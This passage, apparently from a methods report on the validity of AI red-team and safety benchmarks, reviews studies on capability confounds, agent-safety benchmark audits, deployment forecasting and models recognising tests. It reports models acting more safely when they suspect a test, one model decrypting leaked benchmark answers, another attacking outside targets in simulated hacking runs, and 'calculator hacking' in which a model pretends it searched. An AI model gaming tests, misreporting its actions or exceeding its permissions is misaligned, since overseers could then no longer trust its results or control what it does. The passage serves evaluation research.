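- Known-groups evidence: it removes the instruction to keep endings secret from one chatbot. That version should score much worse than the original.
- Predictive evidence: it releases the chatbots and counts leaks in conversations with readers. Chatbots with better scores should leak less.

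The psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out the logic of convergent and discriminant evidence in 1959. They stressed that two tests can agree simply because they share a method. Red-team tests that use the same judge can agree for this reason.

### Safety scores and general capability

More capable models do better on most tests, so a safety score may partly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

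Researchers often used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to test alignment with human preferences. Among chat models, the correlation with general capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with each other on average, so MT-Bench was hard to distinguish from a capability test. However, neither MT-Bench nor Chatbot Arena tests resistance to attack.

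Later attack data show a weaker link between capability and resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a recorded talk, Davies reports that capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31). The data came from a competition in which people attacked models in many different situations. Davies attributes the much larger recent gains in resistance to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

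A safety score can correlate with capability without being contaminated by it. A capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request, in which case its capability is one cause of its resistance. Low capability can also inflate a safety score, because a weak model may seem safe when it is merely incompetent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

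In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that researchers do not yet understand well how capability relates to robustness. They recommend reporting the two separately.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025.

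| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Items | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Correctly judging whether records of agents' actions are unsafe | 571 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools | 300 | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Refusing harmful multi-step tasks, or failing to complete them | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignoring hidden instructions while working in a simulated workplace | 100 | 5 |

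To measure capability, they gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA.

R-Judge's headline score, F1, is flawed because a program can outscore some models by calling every record unsafe. F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe). Such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of all records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

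The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure capability. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16, although it was calculated from the same answers.

Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and their rankings differed greatly across the three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) but the worst R-Judge specificity (0.04) and the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may have scored well partly because it lacked the ability to complete the tasks. Its InjecAgent score is uncertain because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Counting the invalid outputs as safe would raise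 the score to 0.74, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12.

The rank correlations were 0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The benchmarks probably don't disagree because they have too few items, since the two halves ranked the models almost identically when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half.

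Each benchmark tests a different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't regard this disagreement as a fault in any of them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a model that reliably refuses a user's harmful request may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page, because refusing the request and resisting the instruction draw on different abilities. Because the benchmarks disagree, none of these scores can be used alone as a general measure of an agent's safety.

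Correlations found in small samples can also disappear when more models are added. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

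They then compared the benchmarks with three outside measures:

- success on 40 customer-service tasks
- avoidance of blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios
- resistance to 50 forbidden requests, each under three published attack templates.

For each safety score, they first removed the part of both measures that the capability score predicted, then correlated what remained.

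| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to attack is the clearest convergent evidence in the study. Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain it, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with refusing harmless requests. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as judges. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. That interval would include zero if the two models without AgentHarm results had been very safe.

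The small correlations in the table are weak evidence that the measures are unrelated. With about 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

Capability was associated with more success at ordinary tasks but also with more blackmail and leaking. The association with blackmail and leaking weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models. In a sample of 41, the correlation between capability and resistance to attack rose from 0.08 to 0.34, close to the figure implied by Davies's data. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't appear to be just capability, though the two may be modestly related.

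Wang and colleagues decline to infer a hidden "safety factor" from these scores. In their exploratory analysis of three safety scores and two capability scores, the main component explained 49% of the variance, and AgentHarm pointed in the opposite direction from the other scores. That direction changed when they left out Meta's models. When they repeated the analysis on ranks and compared the result with random data, no component was stronger than chance would produce. Their sample of 18 models is too small for this kind of analysis; the study that found three factors in eight safety benchmarks had 134.

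### Models with their refusals removed

Known-groups evidence is useful when testers have no correct labels to compare scores with. *When No Benchmark Exists* gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that wants to choose the safer of two models but has no suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian.

The paper describes SimpleAudit, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, questions the target model over several turns and another grades the conversation. To validate the scores, the researchers compared safety-trained models with "abliterated" versions, which have similar capabilities but no longer refuse requests. A valid safety score should clearly separate the two.

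One study compared safe and abliterated versions (the latter modified to suppress refusals) of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, at three sizes. The researchers tested them on eight Norwegian scenarios, running each version ten times. With the strongest auditor and judge they could run locally, a random run of the safe version had a 98% to 100% chance of scoring above a random run of the abliterated one. Across all reliable combinations of auditor and judge, the lowest figure was 89%.

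The researchers also required the scores to be stable across runs and to depend more on the target model than on the auditor or judge. They measured each role's influence with partial η², the share of variation a role explains after excluding what the other two explain. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these shares needn't add up to 1).

The researchers applied the same checks to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. They also compared a small safety-trained model with a larger one to see which dimensions followed model size instead of safety.

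| How the dimension behaved | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never or rarely registered anything | 21 |
| Registered something, but didn't clearly respond to either contrast | 3 |
| Responded only to removal of refusals | 4 |
| Responded only to model size | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

The "concerning" dimension passed all three checks, separating safe from abliterated models at least 99% of the time, although it also varied with model size. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended strongly on the target model but didn't reliably separate the two versions, because it varied with model size. "Admirable" failed because its scores depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. An average of all 38 dimensions would therefore mix safety with capability and the effect of the judge.

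This validation uses a very easy contrast. A program that just counted refusal phrases would probably separate the models too, but that would not show it could compare two models with good safety training. The ten runs are also repeats of the same model, so the near-perfect separation comes from only three pairs of models, all from one family. The paper acknowledges that this contrast only tests differences due to refusal training, and that experts must still judge whether the scenarios represent the intended use.

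A stronger auditor did not always improve the comparison. Using GPT-5 as the auditor pushed the scores of all the safe models into a narrow band, which hid the differences between them. An auditor that can make every model fail is useful for finding failures but not for ranking models.

### Forecasting misbehaviour after release

The most direct test of prediction comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave in ChatGPT.

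One forecast used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This method is similar to a red-team test with a fixed set of prompts. For the other forecast, the researchers simulated deployment by taking a random sample of recent conversations and having the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 judge labelled these replies and, after release, the new model's replies in real conversations.

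The researchers first checked whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the right direction 7 times (54%), which is about chance level, and simulated deployment did so 12 times (92%).

With only thirteen cases, seven correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 25% to 81%, and a paired test of the difference between the two methods would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Still, the result does not support the idea that a better score on adversarial prompts means less misbehaviour in ordinary use.

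Simulated deployment had limits too. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were closer to the real rates than those from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. But across all 20 categories, it did only about as well as a naive forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Simulated deployment predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

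Across 60 combinations of model and category, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and even the naive forecast would reflect that. The same judge labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so some of the agreement may come from the judge making the same mistakes on both.

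The poor result for challenging prompts is not surprising, because they test how a model handles inputs that defeated earlier models, and such inputs make up a tiny part of ordinary traffic. The score may still be a good measure of resistance to determined attackers, even if it is a poor measure of safety for typical users. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

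Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models twice, by their rates on WildChat and in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour related to agents and tools, which WildChat hardly covers.

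Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models from several companies on WildChat and Petri. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97, even though WildChat consists mostly of short everyday conversations and Petri uses artificial scenarios designed to reveal serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious cases, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. A third possibility is that newer models do better on both measures, in which case release dates could explain much of the agreement.

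### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test of 1,000 prompts can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures by estimating each prompt's probability of producing forbidden behaviour, even if none of the sampled replies showed it.

They found that if *p* is the highest of these probabilities among *n* prompts, −log₁₀ *p* shrinks as a power of *n*. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. With 10,000 prompts, it should shrink by another third, to about 2.7, which gives a probability of about 0.2%. With 100,000 prompts, the probability should be about 1.7%.

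Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

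This study used another sample from the same set of machine-written prompts to stand in for deployment. In Kane's terms, the results support generalisation to more prompts of the same kind, but not extrapolation to the prompts of real attackers.

### Incident records and hidden attacks

No published study appears to have tested whether models with worse red-team scores go on to cause more incidents. Public databases of AI incidents might be a natural standard for checking the scores, because they record harm that occurs outside any test.

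Such a study would be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that two of the best-known databases define incidents differently and that people systematically under-report AI harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also lists reporting bias as a limitation of such data. Researchers would also need to know how much people used each model. If one chatbot has 20 recorded incidents among 100 million users and another has two among one million, the second has fewer incidents but ten times the rate.

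*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses reports of real failures to suggest new test scenarios and find gaps in existing tests. This can improve content validity, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores predict anything.

A critic could object that predictive evidence is too much to ask for. Serious attacks are rare, and successful attackers have good reason to hide them. Developers also usually fix the weaknesses they discover before release, so the failures that a bad score predicts may never happen.

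Rarity is a problem mainly for the most severe failures. The publisher could probably count leaked endings in its logs, and OpenAI measured misbehaviour that occurred only a few times in 100,000 replies. Developers can also avoid the problem of later fixes by testing the exact version they release, publishing a forecast and checking it afterwards.

Sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this. That would help only if past conversations resemble the ones that will cause the new failure.

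Hidden attacks are harder to deal with. The OpenAI study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker's conversations could easily be among those excluded. Even when an attack is in the data, the judge may fail to recognise it, and a red-team test that used the same judge would probably have missed it too.

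Hired attackers are a reasonable substitute for data on real attacks. They can work for days against the released version of a model, report every success and use methods that the original test didn't include. If models with better red-team scores consistently took them longer to break, that would be good convergent evidence. Construct validation can proceed without data on real attacks, but nobody yet knows how much a 10-point drop in attack success rate reduces the number of successful real attacks.

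## Studies of models that behave differently under test

A red-team score predicts ordinary behaviour only if the model responds to test prompts as it would to prompts from real users. The model may recognise the test and act more safely than usual. Its developer may have trained it on the test items, or the company that hosts it may change it after the test without telling anyone.

Human testing has similar problems. Job applicants often describe themselves on personality questionnaires as calmer and tidier than they are. Pupils can memorise the answers to a leaked exam paper, and coaching can raise a score without improving anything else. An impostor can take a driving test in someone else's name, so the licence goes to an untested driver.

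A language model usually has to work out from the prompt whether it is being tested, so it may recognise some test items and miss others. Job applicants, by contrast, know that a questionnaire is part of their application, so any of them can fake their answers.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation was a test, search its written reasoning for mentions of being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first two methods can disagree. When the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared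 with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Test | Sign of recognition | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | Remark in the reasoning | 50.6% |
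| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high reasoning | The same tests | Remark in the reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | The same tests | Remark in the reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Remark in the reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same coding work | Remark in the reasoning | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment test | Spoken or written remark | About 9% |
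| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same audit | Internal signs linked to a choice | 36% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank developers, but within each test the newer model shows more recognition that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Neo Research, the lab behind that finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

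The rate at which a model recognizes tests is hard to interpret without a comparison rate from real use, because the model may also mistake real users for testers. In Donnelly and colleagues' data, the open model Qwen3.5-27B remarked on being evaluated in 14.0% of its HarmBench replies, but also in 9.5% of its replies to real conversations from WildChat. Some WildChat users do try out attacks, so not all of the 9.5% are mistakes.

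Counting remarks may also become less reliable as models gain control over their written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules, such as avoiding certain words, while reasoning. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether activations could reveal that a model had recognised a test when its reasoning didn't mention it. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but to leave that recognition out of its reasoning, so they knew which replies involved recognition. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading activations could reliably predict the sign.

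Without special instructions, the trained model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but to none of its HarmBench replies. It seems to have learned mainly to recognize the format of an exam, so this result is more informative about exam questions than about attacks.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognition distorts a score only if it changes what the model does:

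error in the failure rate = share of items recognised × change in the failure rate on those items

Suppose the publisher's chatbot recognises 40% of the test prompts as tests. It leaks the ending on 10% of these, but would have leaked it on 25% if they had looked real. The test therefore understates the leak rate by 0.40 × 15, or 6 percentage points. A chatbot that recognised every prompt but replied as usual would get an accurate score.

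It is difficult to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a blatantly dangerous request is easier to recognise as a test and also easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

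Experiments that vary whether a model is told it is being tested provide better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put models in an environment designed to elicit cheating, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that successive models from the same developer can respond very differently to the same information.

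Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

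Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic found that the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse, while most other results changed little. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. Anthropic offers another explanation, that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the model would make the same check with a real attacker, and suppressing it would remove a real defence.

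The size of the effect varies across other experiments. In one cited by Donnelly and colleagues, strengthening or weakening test awareness had effects that differed in size and even direction between models. In another they cite, adding or removing remarks about a test barely changed the answers of open models.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the results would be weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The Institute warns against assuming that it did, because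 models in earlier security incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which an early version of the model seemed to recognise a test, but its behaviour varied. In some, its activations suggested that it took the conversation for a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied anyway. In others, it behaved well and never mentioned the test. Good behaviour in a recognised test therefore does not prove that a model is faking.

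OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about a test in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A second model identifies these cases by reading the reasoning, so the label doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behavior. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% without the tasks on which either model mentioned a test, so the improvement isn't explained by recognition that the models mentioned, though it could still be explained by recognition they didn't mention.

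Developers rarely report enough to calculate the error. cheema notes that Anthropic's 43% counts transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice, but that the system card gives little information on whether those choices became safer, or by how much. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that behaviour depends on the test setting. Apollo Research similarly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

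### Detecting an unusual pattern of answers

An examiner who suspects faking can look for improbable patterns in the results. Person-fit statistics measure how well a test-taker's passes and failures match what an IRT model predicts for its ability. For example, suppose two chatbots take a test of six items with equal discrimination:

| Item | Predicted chance of passing | Chatbot D | Chatbot E |
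|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | 80% | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 60% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 40% | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | 20% | Fail | Pass |
| 6 | 10% | Fail | Pass |

Both pass three items, so they get the same ability estimate. The probability of D's pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.19. The probability of E's is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.00006, roughly 2,900 times smaller.

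The usual statistic, l_z, puts this on a standard scale:

l_z = (ln(probability of the pattern) − its expected value) / its standard deviation

In this test the expected value is −3.00 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so D scores 1.1 and E scores −5.3. A large negative score means the pattern is very surprising.

Several causes could produce the same score. E's developer may have trained it on the three hard items, or E may become cautious only when a prompt looks like a famous attack. The judge may have made mistakes, or the items may depend on two abilities, with E strong in one and weak in the other.

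Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on HarmBench's direct requests, using item properties from their study of eight benchmarks. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. The instruction applied to every request, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. They set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 10% of 171 models without the instruction.

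| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 31 | 90% |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| Every request | 31 | 35% |

Person-fit misses most uniform caution because a model that is more careful everywhere produces the same pattern as a naturally more resistant one. To catch it, the researchers ran a 40-item test and compared the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind.

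The comparison needs an earlier score from when the model was behaving normally. If a model has been extra cautious in every test since its release, its past and present scores will agree. Adding a second check can only add false alarms, so the combined rate is probably above 10%.

Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, most flags may be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models change their behaviour under test and a person-fit statistic flags 45 of them (90%). It will also flag 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the 140 flagged models will have changed their behaviour. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model further, but it is not enough to disqualify the model.

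The main limitation is that the researchers produced the changes through instructions, not training. A model told to be extremely cautious does little to make its answers look natural. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly, and that they haven't shown their methods would catch a model trained to evade them. A model with information about the item difficulties could pass a few more medium-difficulty items and produce an entirely ordinary pattern.

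### Silent changes behind the interface

Most testers reach a commercial model over the internet and can't see which version they are testing. As a safeguard, they can save the model's answers and repeat the same items later. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this a response fingerprint. They collected new answers from 16 services on 500 chosen items each and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models. Two of the services appeared to be the same model under different names, because each one's answers were closer to the other's than to its own earlier answers.

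Comparing results on individual items can distinguish models that a score cannot. A 40-item ability test could not distinguish 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, but a typical pair among those 41 differed on 1,052 items.

One service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months. The researchers concluded that the model had changed, because they expected ordinary variation to change only 2.0% of items. That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.0% being right for this service, but the median service in their repeated collections changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items.

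Sometimes a product switches between models by design. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, passed certain requests from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded this in a separate log. Evaluators who didn't search the log would have credited both models' answers to Fable 5. Evaluators also had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers use. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with such switches turned on, results were slightly worse on several measures because the older models were less aligned.

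### Keeping an item bank usable

Test items become less useful when developers deliberately train models on them or when the items leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, had spread online through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test could find them. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

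A model can learn to refuse the particular prompts in a red-team test, even though the test has no answer key. Suppose the publisher's chatbot reveals endings on 2% of the published items and 24% of new items of the same kind and difficulty. The low rate on the published items then mostly reflects learned refusals of those particular items. OpenAI built a similar check into its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by taking half of them from an automated attacker that it had not used to create training data.

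Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models passed almost every item, and it warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new scores.

Choosing test prompts because they defeated an older model biases its comparison with a newer one. Suppose two chatbots are equally resistant, and each always fails on its own random 20% of 500 candidate prompts. A tester keeps the 100 prompts that defeat the older chatbot. The older one will fail on all 100 and the newer one on about 20, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed its jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors on those prompts probably overstates the improvement.

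IRT usually sets the average ability of the tested models to zero, so the same number means something different in each generation. Linking corrects for this by placing new items on the old scale. The tester keeps some old items, called anchors, in the new test. Suppose the anchors had an average difficulty of 0.4 in the old bank, and the tester gets −0.8 when estimating it again with newer models. The items haven't changed, so the newer models must be 1.2 units more resistant on average. Adding 1.2 to every new estimate puts it on the old scale, so a new item's difficulty of 0.5 becomes 1.7. If the items' discriminations have also changed scale, the tester has to adjust the spread as well.

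This method fails if developers have trained on the anchors. If training lowers the anchors' average difficulty to −1.8, for example, the tester would add 2.2 instead of 1.2 and overstate the newer models' resistance by one unit. She can drop anchors that became much easier than the rest, but this won't work if every anchor has leaked.

### Whether to publish the items

Keeping test prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them and avoids giving criminals working attacks. But testing a commercial model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so a private test also needs an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on them.

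Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from finding bad ones. Chouldechova and colleagues needed public prompts to show that many "harmful" prompts asked for nothing forbidden. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish item texts, test conditions and replies along with the results for each item, whenever the law and ethics allow. In its example, newer models generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than older models had on MMLU itself. Overall scores alone can't show whether models improved, the test became saturated or the items leaked, but results for each item can help distinguish these explanations.

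In response to the objection that publication causes contamination, the paper argues that the problem is manageable. It proposes shared records of where each test item has been used, whether it is public and whether anyone has found it in training data. These records would help testers retire leaked items but couldn't make those items useful again.

The case for keeping red-team prompts secret is strongest while they are in use. Evaluators could publish the results for each prompt immediately under a code number, let independent auditors read the prompts in confidence, and release the prompts when they retire them. Anyone could then use the coded results to check item discrimination and person-fit, but not whether a prompt asks for something forbidden. The public would have to rely on the auditors for that until the prompt was retired, and companies might already have used the scores to decide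 which models to release by then. MLCommons has its own disclosure rules for its jailbreak benchmark.

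## A complete benchmark in operation: MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0

In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published a benchmark that tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past their safeguards. MLCommons documented every stage of this red-team evaluation, from choosing the models to grading them. The accompanying paper, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, presents the release as a first run that shows where measurement error comes from, so that MLCommons can reduce that error in the next run. It also reports its own weaknesses in unusual detail, so readers can trace how an error at one stage affects the final grade.

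### Choosing models, requests and attacks

MLCommons chose from chat models that anyone can download and that the hosting company Together AI offered. It divided them at 31 billion parameters into "accessible" and "large" models, then selected the models in each group with the most downloads in the previous month, taking at most one per developer. It selected ten models but lost two when Together AI changed its service, which left three accessible models and five large ones.

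This rule stops testers from picking models that suit their attacks, but it leaves out closed models such as Claude, so the eight models don't represent what most people use. MLCommons excluded closed models partly because it could not stop their developers from keeping the test prompts.

MLCommons chose the seed prompts from about 12,000 public prompts in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. Twelve models answered each prompt in its plain form, and MLCommons kept the prompts that drew at least two replies its judge rated unsafe. For each of the 11 types of harm, MLCommons then kept the 75 prompts with the most safe replies, and two reviewers chose the 24 that were clearest and easiest to adapt to different attacks. This gave 264 seed prompts.

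The filter should remove many prompts that ask for nothing forbidden, since a harmless question rarely draws two unsafe replies. But it also partly determines the rate of unsafe replies to plain prompts. A prompt that only just passes has drawn unsafe replies from two of 12 models, or 17%, and the ranking favours such prompts. The rate for plain prompts therefore doesn't measure how often models misbehave on harmful requests in general. Developers may also have trained their models on the prompts, which are public. MLCommons plans to draw future seed prompts from its private set.

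The benchmark uses 12 attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. MLCommons classified each one by its main mechanism, using a taxonomy of four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. It included at least one attack from every category, but left one out of the analysis because the judge could not assess it properly. The results therefore cover 11 attacks in seven categories, and at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms. They don't cover multi-turn conversations, images or agents that use tools. Stating these limits improves content validity, because readers can see which parts of the specification the results don't cover.

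Many attacks have adjustable settings. MLCommons tried various settings on three models, using about 15 prompts that were not among the scored ones, and kept the most successful settings. This avoided tuning the attacks to the scored prompts, but one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight under test. One attack had also used a version of Qwen to write its prompts.

MLCommons calculated that removing that one attack would lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is the rate over all 11 attacks. If R is 40%, the limit is 6 percentage points. This limit doesn't cover the choice of settings, which could have made every adjustable attack slightly more effective against Qwen.

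### Scoring the replies

Under the scoring standard, each reply gets a score from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimisation measures how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, but only enablement counts for privacy and sexual content.

If the publisher's chatbot condemned people who spoil endings and then named the murderer, its reply would score 0 for legitimisation and 2 for enablement, making it a violation. A judge that looked only for signs of refusal could easily miss it.

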